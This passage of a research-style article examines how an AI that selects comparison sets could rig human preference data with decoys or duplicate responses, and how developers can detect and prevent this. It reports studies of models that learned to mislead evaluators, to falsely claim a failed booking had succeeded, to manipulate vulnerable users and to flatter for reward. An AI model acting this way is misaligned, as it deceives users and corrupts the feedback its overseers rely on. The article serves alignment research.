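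Suppose a chatbot offers drafts to a user and earns a reward if the user accepts any of them. A user who accepts none goes to another source, which is as attractive as the competitor in the kettle example. With the same invented scores and pull as before, the results are:

| Drafts offered | User accepts any draft | User accepts the target |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 45% | 45% |
| Target and a reworded copy | 45% | 23% |
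| Target and the decoy | 58% | 54% |
| Target and a different draft of equal quality | 62% | 31% |

Adding the decoy earns more reward than offering the target alone, but adding a second good draft earns even more. The decoy would need a pull above 0.64, instead of 0.45, to be the better choice. A reward for any accepted draft therefore mostly encourages the model to offer useful variety, unless it can't write a second good draft.

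The decoy is clearly the best choice if only the target earns the reward. This could happen if a company made money from one of the products its chatbot recommended, or if the model had learned for some other reason to favour a particular kind of answer.

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a website displays, are in a similar situation because they show several items at once and learn from what users pick. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) notes that some items can change how users respond to others, so the value of a selection depends on how users choose. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) lists decoy and contrast effects among the biases that such systems should model. No published experiment appears to show a recommender learning to add decoys. A recommender that used the logit model to predict choices would predict no benefit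 from adding them, because in that model an added item can only reduce the other items' shares of users' choices.

### When the system chooses the question

A system could have a stronger incentive to rig its comparisons if it chooses what to ask raters and later earns reward by the standard their answers set. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analysed this problem for systems that learn their goal while pursuing it.

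Their main example is a child who chooses between two careers by asking a parent, whose answer becomes the child's goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1, on the assumption that banking is easier to do well in. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. The child would ask the mother even if that meant losing a point under either goal, because 9 points is more than the 1 point from asking the father.

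Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's behaviour can change which goal it expects to end up with. Write $h$ for the complete record of what the learner does and observes, $\pi$ for its way of behaving, and $P(R \mid h)$ for the probability that the record leads it to adopt the reward function $R$. The expected reward function is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi] = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

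The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every $\pi$ at every stage of learning. Uninfluenceability is a stricter condition, which requires that facts about the world determine the reward function and that the learner can only discover them. For example, if both parents are certain to give the same answer, asking either one only reveals that answer.

A set chooser could rig its goal in the same way. Suppose a system must find out whether users want brief or thorough answers, and will then earn reward by that standard. It writes brief answers well and would earn 9 points for them, but its thorough answers contain mistakes and would earn only 5. If one rater's choice settles the matter, the plain kettle pair gives the system an expected reward of

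$$0.45 \times 9 + 0.55 \times 5 = 6.8$$

With the decoy added, 58% of raters choose a brief answer, counting the few who pick the decoy. The expected reward rises to

$$0.58 \times 9 + 0.42 \times 5 \approx 7.3$$

The incentive is larger if a majority of many raters decides. The plain pair would almost certainly lead to the thorough standard and earn the system 5 points, while the set with the decoy would almost certainly lead to the brief standard and earn it 9. The system would then gain from adding the decoy even if it lost up to 4 points for doing so.

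Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple simulated agents on a version of the career problem. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Its goal then remained an even mixture of the two careers, and it went straight for the banker's reward. This was worth 4.9 points by the agent's own measure but -0.1 by the parents' standard. A set chooser could likewise avoid a comparison it expected to go against the target.

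Even an unriggable process can be manipulated. In another example, a coin flip decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if that side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the average doesn't change, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

The researchers' remedy is to define the goal by what the learner would have been told if it had followed a fixed default behaviour, such as always asking the mother. For a system that chooses which responses raters compare, the standard could be what raters would have preferred in sets drawn by a fixed rule. The system could still choose comparisons to learn about that standard, but changing the raters' answers would no longer change the standard.

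Current training mostly lacks the conditions for this kind of rigging. Developers usually fit the reward model and train the language model in separate stages, and the selection rules described earlier favor informative comparisons, whatever the result. A system would have an incentive to rig comparisons if it controlled them and its measure of success included reward from later rounds. It would also have to learn that a choice made now increases its reward much later, which is harder than learning that a particular sentence pleases a rater.

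### How models have learned to sway people

No published study appears to show a language model learning to rig a comparison set. The closest evidence is about models that learned to win approval by changing the text or actions in a single response.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct, allowing three minutes for each answer and 10 for each program. Approval rose after training, while actual correctness barely changed. People also became more likely to approve wrong outputs:

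| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and defended them with more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote.

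A later critique casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original study's code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model did not see the passages at all. The language model had little chance of finding the right answer, so it could gain reward mainly by sounding right.

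Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. They did not test the other question-answering setting or repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The original result may still hold when a model can't earn reward honestly. By the same reasoning, a system would gain more from a decoy when it can't improve the target itself.

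In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

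This second strategy comes closest to choosing the question, because the chatbot changed what the user had to evaluate. It also suggests that blocking one way of winning approval can encourage a subtler one. But the simulated users may have been easier to sway than real ones, and the chatbot influenced them through conversation rather than by choosing which responses they compared.

Williams and colleagues also found that a model could learn to target a small group. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to use background information to identify the users who would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour, and to encourage that behaviour only in them, even when they made up 2% of the total. The researchers point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its response. A system that selects comparisons for known users would have the kind of information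 that made this targeting possible.

Training was less successful when rewards arrived later. In exploratory tests with conversations of up to 10 steps, it was unstable and didn't significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. This offers some reassurance about rigging, which depends on delayed rewards, but better training methods could change the result.

In a more recent study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to produce responses that users would mark with a heart emoji. In a live test with real users and at least a million prompts per version, the version trained hardest on this signal received 28% more hearts than the baseline but did worse on the researchers' measure of helpfulness. Too much weight on hearts could lead a model to end messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending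 Love!", because people often used the emoji when saying goodbye.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in use, reports similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users often gave them at the end of conversations, where flattery was common, and a reward model trained on them scored long answers above clarifying questions. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training directly on such signals and used them only to help rank candidate responses. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

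### Easier ways to win

These examples also give reason to doubt that training would lead a model to use decoys. If a model can win approval by adding a friendly sentence, it has little need for a second response that makes the first look better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes sycophancy as a reliable path to high reward, whatever the quality of the answer.

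The kettle figures show why flattery might be easier to learn than using a decoy. A flattering sentence that added 0.45 points to the target's own score would give it 56% of the votes in a plain pair, the same share it gets of the votes for target or competitor when the decoy is present. Flattery doesn't take up a place in the set, and the algorithm credits the reward directly to the response that contains it. The system also doesn't have to estimate how one response will change raters' opinion of another.

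Length has similar advantages. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model trained on Stack Exchange upvotes learned to write longer answers of lower quality. A developer could penalize length and flattery, but that would make decoys relatively more attractive, just as filtering did for the subtler strategy in the booking task. Even then, training could reinforce decoys only if the model first produced some effective ones by chance and the training setup gave them credit.

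### Tilting without an aim

A set chooser can also favour a target when nothing in its training rewards this. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens, but several ordinary selection rules could cause it.

A rule that selects for variety could skew comparisons by accident. Suppose a program selects four answers whose wording differs as much as possible. Long answers can be worded in more ways than short ones, so the program might pick three thorough answers and one brief one. If raters saw the thorough answers as equivalent, this selection would help the brief answer just as deliberately adding copies of its competitor would.

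A program that selected answers for variety in length would have a different bias. It would tend to include a very short answer and a very long one, which could favor answers of medium length through the compromise effect. Variety can also correct a bias, because a set with only one answer of each kind has no copies to split the votes.

Training for variety could build such a bias into the model that writes the candidates. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a model that writes several solutions to a problem and then combines them into a final answer. The developers reward the set of solutions if at least one is correct, which encourages the model to try different approaches, and they reward the final answer separately. In mathematics, they can check the result against the correct answer. If the same method produced candidates for human raters, the reward for variety would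 not account for how each candidate affected raters' opinions of the others.

Selecting informative comparisons carries another risk, because it often picks closely matched pairs, where a decoy can most easily change which response raters prefer. If the developer then adds responses to those pairs so that raters can rank larger sets, some may act as decoys by chance. Their effects would partly cancel out across prompts unless the rule for choosing the added responses consistently picked the same kind.

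A developer could also turn an accidental bias into a lasting one. Suppose a company tries 10 rules for building comparison sets, trains a model with each, and keeps the rule whose model scores highest on its own reward model. If good brief answers are easier to write than good thorough ones, a rule that biases raters towards brevity may produce the highest score. The company would adopt that rule even though neither the developers nor the model had tried to favour brevity. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the whole process would be riggable, and the company would have rigged it by searching for a better rule.

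## How can a tilted comparison set be detected and prevented?

A developer who suspects that a set chooser favours one kind of response can check by running an experiment on the raters. Preventing the problem is harder, because a set chooser can sway raters, split their votes or choose comparisons that distort the reward model, and most remedies block only some of these methods.

### Randomising the third response

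In the kettle example, the developer would keep the target and the competitor in every set and randomly assign raters to see either the third response that the set chooser picked or one drawn at random from the same pool. The developer would then discard choices of the third response and compare the target's share of the remaining choices in the two groups. Under IIA, this share does not depend on the third response, so a reliable difference means that the set chooser's pick affected the result.

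Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the target's true share in the two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many choices:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Suppose the target gets 45% with a random third response. The invented decoy raises this to 56.25% (54 of every 96 choices). The table also includes the weaker pulls implied by the experiments with gambles and houses:

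| Target's share with the chosen response | Source of the figure | Choices needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 56.25% | Invented kettle decoy | 306 |
| 53.5% | Gambling experiment | 540 |
| 48% | A shift of three points | 4,300 |
| 47.5% | House experiment | 6,200 |

A shift of three points is worth detecting even though it would leave the competitor ahead. Under the formula for ideal training, it would raise the target's share of the trained model's answers from 12% to 31% at the higher setting ($\beta = 10$).

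Few responses appear more than once, so the developer would have to pool many prompts and test a trait, such as brevity. Testing 20 traits at the 5% level would produce one false alarm on average. A standard correction raises the minimum sample size from 306 to about 580.

The developer could also run the test continuously. Separate software would replace the third response in a random 5% of sets after the set chooser had submitted them, so the set chooser could not behave differently during the test. Detecting a three-point shift would take about 2,300 randomised choices, which would require a log of about 45,000 choices.

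This test also detects added copies of the competitor. In the earlier example, a second copy leaves the original competitor with 27.5% of the votes, so the target's share of the votes cast for either of them rises to 62%. To tell copies from decoys, the developer could show a third group the plain pair. A copy leaves the target's share of all votes at 45%, while a decoy that sways raters increases it.

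The test does not detect the distortion caused by splitting rankings into pairs, because in that case the third response does not change how anyone ranks the other two. To detect it, the developer would have to compare the reward model's prediction with direct votes. In the earlier ranking example, the model predicted that the target would beat the competitor 59% of the time, but the target won only 45%. About 100 direct comparisons would usually be enough to reveal a gap of that size.

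In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models acting as judges. They asked two Llama 3 models to rank three responses, then replaced one and checked whether the order of the other two reversed. The order reversed in 7 to 17% of cases, and more often when the replaced response came first in the list. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, and reversals in opposite directions could cancel out. The result therefore shows the judges were sensitive to the set, but not that anyone could steer them towards a particular response.

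### Why existing records can mislead

A developer might prefer to look for context effects in choices already on record. Seshadri and colleagues propose fitting both the logit model and the CDM, which adds pulls between responses, and comparing how well they explain the choices. The likelihood $L$ is the probability that a fitted model gives to all the choices people actually made. The test statistic is

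$$D = 2\,(\ln L_{\text{CDM}} - \ln L_{\text{logit}})$$

The CDM always fits at least as well as the logit model, which is a special case of it. With $n$ kinds of response, the CDM has $n(n-2)$ extra parameters, and the test is whether $D$ is larger than those parameters would produce by chance. For six kinds of response, $D$ must exceed about 36.

In simulations with six options, the test wrongly rejected IIA slightly less than 5% of the time, as intended. A version that allowed any pattern of choices wrongly rejected it far too often. Seshadri and colleagues also applied their test to surveys of how people in the San Francisco area travelled to work and to the shops, and it strongly rejected IIA.

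However, rejecting IIA does not prove that the available options changed anyone's preferences. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, describe what can go wrong when the options people see depend on what they like. In their example, a quarter of people are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat 25% of the time. The rest are dog people, who choose a dog 75% of the time. Nobody ever picks a fish, and offering one changes nobody's mind. But dog people usually see a set that includes a fish, and cat people usually see one that doesn't:

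| Set | Cat people who see it | Dog people who see it | Recorded share choosing a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Cat, dog and fish | 25% | 75% | 70% |

If everyone had seen both sets, 62.5% would have chosen the dog from each, so the fish does not raise the dog's share. The fish looks like a powerful decoy in the records, which even appear to violate regularity, because the two sets were shown to people with different preferences. A system that shows brief answers and their decoys mainly to people who like brevity would create the same false decoy effect.

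The error can also hide a real effect. Suppose half the raters choose the kettle target 60% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time. If only the second half see the decoy, a pull of 0.45 raises their rate to 40%. The records then show the target winning 60% of the time without the decoy and 40% with it, even though the decoy raised the target's rate by 10 points among the raters who saw it.

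Tomlinson and colleagues prove that such confounding can produce any pattern of choices, even if every person obeys IIA. Without information about the people choosing, it is impossible to tell from the records whether context effects or confounding caused an IIA violation.

The travel surveys are a real example. Their compilers listed walking as an option only for people who lived within four miles of their destination, and driving only for people with a licence and a car in the household. When Tomlinson and colleagues accounted for travellers' characteristics, the CDM no longer fitted significantly better than a model without pulls (p = 0.08 for work and 0.36 for shopping). The apparent context effects probably came mostly from differences between people.

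One solution is to weight each recorded choice by the inverse of the probability that a person of that kind would see that set. If dog people saw a particular pair a quarter of the time, each of their choices from it would count four times. This makes the data resemble an experiment with randomly assigned sets, but it requires every kind of person to have some chance of seeing every set. The records must also contain all the information about each person that influenced which set they saw.

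When Tomlinson and colleagues applied these weights to hotel bookings on Expedia, users seemed much less put off by high prices. The site had probably shown people hotels that already suited them, leaving price as the main difference. The weights reduced the apparent context effects involving price but did not remove them. A developer could use the same method on raters' choices, but the correction would fail if the system that chose the comparison sets used information about raters that it did not record.

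### Drawing the responses at random

The simplest safeguard is to use software outside the generator's control to draw the responses, their order and the raters who see them. The generator then cannot match a decoy to a target, or a set to a rater whose tastes it can predict.

Suppose a pool of 30 responses contains the target, the competitor and one effective decoy. If a set of four includes the target and competitor and the other two responses are drawn at random, it has a 7% chance of including the decoy. If the other responses have no effect, the reward model would place the target about 0.17 points behind the competitor, close to the 0.20 it would learn from comparisons of the two alone. Including the decoy every time would put the target 0.25 points ahead.

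Random draws give less protection if the generator writes the whole pool, since it could write many decoys. Random draws also don't prevent the vote-splitting that Xu and colleagues found when a model writes one kind of response most of the time.

Sampling each response independently also reduces variety. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, independent samples reflected traditional values far less often than responses written together. A developer could keep some of that variety by having the model write several batches for the same prompt, then drawing one response from each batch. The model could still write decoys, but without information about which responses would appear beside them.

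### Showing only pairs

Showing raters only two responses at a time prevents most of the effects that psychologists have studied, because there is no third response to act as a decoy, make the target a compromise or split the competitor's votes. An earlier pair can still influence a later one.

To stop the set chooser from distorting the reward model through its choice of pairs, a developer would also need a fixed schedule that compares every pair in the pool equally often, or at least guarantees enough direct comparisons between the main responses. Even then, a weak response in the pool can reverse the fitted order of two others, as the colour experiment with green showed. To avoid this, the developer could fit scores only to direct comparisons between the kinds of response that matter, or combine votes with another method, such as a maximal lottery.

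The main drawback of showing pairs separately is the extra reading. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, so raters would read 12 responses instead of four. With nine responses, they would read 72 instead of nine. Six independent judgements contain more information than six pairs from one person's ranking, which partly makes up for the extra reading.

### Scoring one response at a time

If raters score each response alone, no other response on the screen can influence them, and the target's average score does not depend on which opponents it faced. This method therefore avoids the problems caused by copies and by uneven comparisons.

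Tripathi and colleagues found that single scores also gave some protection against superficial changes. They used MT-Bench, a set of questions answered by several language models, and recorded which of two answers each judge model preferred. A language model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to alter its facts. They measured how often the rewritten answer won.

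In a separate test on formatting instructions, they compared pairs of answers that both followed every instruction, so the correct verdict was a tie:

| Judge | Verdict changed, pairs | Verdict changed, single scores | Ties, pairs | Ties, single scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
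| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

Comparing answers in pairs seems to push the judges to find a difference even when the answers differ only in tone. Single scores still reflected quality, since the better answer scored higher when the other broke some of the instructions. But the judges were language models and the experiment changed the answers themselves, so it does not show how much single scores would reduce a decoy's effect on people.

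Single scores can be hard to compare across raters, because one rater's 5 may be another's 7. Two good answers may also get the same score, although raters would easily pick one if they saw both. Even without a comparison set, a system could raise the target's average by assigning it to lenient raters, so developers who collect single scores still need to assign raters at random.

### Removing copies or giving them less weight

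A developer could delete near-copies before raters see a set. This would take little effort and stop the simplest form of vote-splitting, but a system could evade the filter by writing answers that are worded differently but that raters regard as equivalent.

A strict filter would also remove useful comparisons. The kettle target and a version without its rinsing step are nearly identical, and comparing them is a good way to teach a reward model that rinsing matters. Showing raters those two answers as a pair, without the competitor, would be better.

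In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang propose keeping the copies but giving them less weight when fitting the reward model. Their method treats each response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together, and weights it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. It then multiplies each pair's influence on the reward model by the weights of both responses.

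They illustrate this with three points at the corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third point reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Together the two points have 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone. They prove that under this method a sufficiently close copy can change the scores only slightly.

They also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three kinds of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. The standard reward model scored romance highest at first, but scored art highest after the researchers added near-copies to the data. With the new weights, adding the near-copies hardly changed the average scores. The researchers say this case study does not show how common the problem is in practice.

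Weighting does not fix every distortion. In the earlier ranking example, suppose the target and its decoy each get a quarter of the weight and the competitor gets half. The fitted chance that the target beats the competitor falls from 59% to 55%, still above the correct 45%. The competitor would rank above the target only if the decoy had less than one-eighth of the weight. The method also uses the recorded win rates unchanged, so it cannot correct for a decoy that sways raters.

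Applying the method to real responses requires a measure of similarity and a definition of the space of possible responses. A set chooser that knew the measure could write copies that the measure treated as different. Since the method gives isolated responses more weight, the set chooser could also add a weak but unusual response to influence the fit. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang's theory also assumes many comparisons of each pair, but a typical response appears in only one comparison, so they suggest grouping similar responses.

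### Correcting for which comparisons raters saw

When some pairs appear more often than others, a developer can correct for it if the probability of selecting each pair is known. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, developed a method for ranking language models that starts with predicted preferences and uses real votes to correct them. For a single pair, a simplified version is

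$$\hat{p} = \hat{\mu} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat{\mu})$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the predicted chance that the target wins, and $n$ is the number of prompts. $S_i$ is 1 if a rater compared the pair on prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\pi_i$ is the probability of selecting the pair, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the target won.

Suppose the model predicts that the target wins 59% of the time, but the true rate is 45%. If the selection rule picks the pair on a tenth of prompts, each vote is given a weight of ten. The average correction is then -14 points, which brings the estimate down to 45%.

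The full method extends this to rankings such as the Borda count. In simulations, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true Borda scores 94 to 97% of the time, compared with 15 to 20% for intervals from the uncorrected predictions.

The correction cannot help if the set chooser never has raters compare the target with the competitor, because there are no votes to reweight. If raters compare them on 1% of prompts, each vote counts 100 times, so a few unusual votes can change the result. Frauen and colleagues acknowledge this instability. Their method also assumes that, for a given prompt, whether a pair gets a label is unrelated to which response would win.

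The selection probabilities must also be accurate, so separate software should make the random draw and record them. Even then, the method corrects only for which pairs raters compared, not for the influence of a decoy they saw beside those pairs.

### Removing context effects from the scores

A reward model could instead take the whole comparison set as input. Like the CDM, it would learn a score for each response and separate terms for how the other responses in the set affect its chance of being chosen. The developer would then discard those terms and train the language model on the scores alone.

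With both kinds of kettle data, such a model could attribute the target's 45% in plain pairs to its score and the increase in the decoy sets to the decoy. As with the CDM, the developer would need sets of different sizes, drawn without regard to raters' tastes. Any context effect that did not fit the model's formula would remain in the scores.

No published reward model appears to do this for AI responses. The closest work may be *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which gives less weight to choices that appear biased. The Bradley-Terry model can include a number $\beta_i$ for how reliably a choice reflects the scores:

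$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_i\,(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

The method lowers $\beta_i$ when the chosen response shows signs of appealing to a known bias, which reduces the effect of that choice on the reward model. The researchers tested it on simulated biased annotations.

Checking the chosen response on its own would not easily catch a decoy, because that response can look normal. In the kettle example, the target response is the same text whether or not a worse version appears beside it. A similar method for catching decoys would have to check the whole comparison set for signs of bias, which requires knowing in advance what an effective decoy looks like.

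### What active selection is worth

Letting an algorithm select informative comparisons can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In the *ActiveUltraFeedback* experiments, this approach matched earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the annotations. Doing without it would be expensive, especially when the raters are doctors or other specialists.

The benefit can be smaller. Frauen and colleagues derived a selection rule that minimises the uncertainty in a ranking and compared it with random selection on the same budget. The average error in the Borda scores was 0.130 with the rule and 0.141 with random selection, and the margins of error overlapped. This study estimated rankings, while the other trained language models, so developers would have to measure the saving for their own task.

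Frauen and colleagues mention mixing their rule with random selection. This is somewhat less efficient but gives every comparison a chance of appearing, which their correction requires. The random comparisons can also be used to test for tilting.

Suppose a company would need 60,000 labels with random selection and 10,000 with active selection. If every set had at least three responses, including a target and a competitor, about 2,800 extra labels from random sets would be enough to detect a three-point shift, bringing the total to only about 13,000. This assumes the best saving from *ActiveUltraFeedback* carries over to larger sets, which nobody seems to have tested.

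The developer could also limit the algorithm to choosing which prompts get more labels and have separate software draw the responses at random. This would keep some of the savings and prevent the algorithm from adding decoys. If the algorithm must choose responses, a model unaffected by the result could select them instead of the model in training.

### What would an undistorted preference be?

Comparing raters' judgments of a chosen set with their judgments of a plain pair can measure a tilt, but seeing two responses together also affects how raters judge each one. For example, a competitor that lists three descaling methods may make the target seem incomplete, even though a user who saw only the target would have been satisfied.

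Different ways of asking can produce different answers even when no one is trying to tilt them. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored responses both individually and in pairs, and the two methods gave inconsistent results in 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers suggest that annotators paid attention to different qualities in each format. The disagreement does not show which format was closer to what the annotators wanted.

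Even perfectly consistent choices may not reveal a group's average scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* includes a proof that no method can always recover these averages from pairwise choices, even with only two people, two responses and unlimited data. Suppose the target wins 45% of the time overall. If both people choose it 45% of the time, its average score is 0.20 below the other response's. If one person chooses it 89.9% of the time and the other 0.1%, it still wins 45% overall, but its average score is 2.36 below the other response's.

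Some influence from a third response may be worth keeping. If the decoy lacks a rinsing step, a rater may notice that the target includes one, realise that it matters, and so have a better reason to choose the target. One test would be to tell all raters beforehand that the kettle needs rinsing. If the decoy then no longer helped the target, its effect probably came from the information it provided.

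A developer can prevent rigging without settling what people truly prefer, by choosing a standard before seeing the results and stopping the system from changing it, much as Armstrong and colleagues proposed with their fixed default behaviour. Since most chatbot users see one answer at a time, scoring each answer on its own might be a sensible standard. For a product that offers several drafts, randomly drawn sets would be closer to actual use.

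### When designers shape the answers

Developers already influence raters through their instructions, examples and choice of question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could influence people deliberately to make their choices easier for an algorithm to interpret. They said they wanted to change how people used their values to choose, without changing the values themselves.

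Participants learned a simple driving game with points for collecting coins and reaching a goal, then compared short clips of two routes. An algorithm might assume that people prefer the clip that earns more points. It might instead assume that they prefer the one with better decisions, even if the reward comes after the clip ends. The researchers tried to move people towards one assumption or the other in three ways:

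| Intervention | People in each group | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying each clip's points or decision quality | 39 to 43 | Significant for both assumptions |
| Teaching people to judge by one of them | 10 | Significant for both in the same game, but only for points in a new game |
| Changing the question | 9 | Small, and significant only for points |

The last intervention replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Reward models generally learned better from the altered choices. The main exception was when people had learned to judge by points and then compared clips from the same game. In a version of the game with random events, a question intended to favour one assumption significantly moved people towards another. A designer can therefore shift raters' answers in an unintended direction.

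The researchers taught everyone the true value of each event in the game, so they could check whether the reward model recovered those values. This differs from rigging because they were not trying to make a particular route win. A decoy for the kettle target, by contrast, favours that target even among raters who value the competitor more. Nobody knows the true values behind people's preferences among chatbot answers, so it is harder to check whether a new question has made those preferences clearer.

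The same methods could become rigging if a developer chose them for their results. Asking "Which answer gets to the point?" would favour brief answers, and a developer might adopt that question after finding that it produced the highest reward. To prevent this, the developer could fix the wording before collecting any votes and test it on pairs where experts had already agreed which answer was better. The brief answer should be better in some pairs and the thorough answer in others, so that a question that favoured brevity would fail the test.
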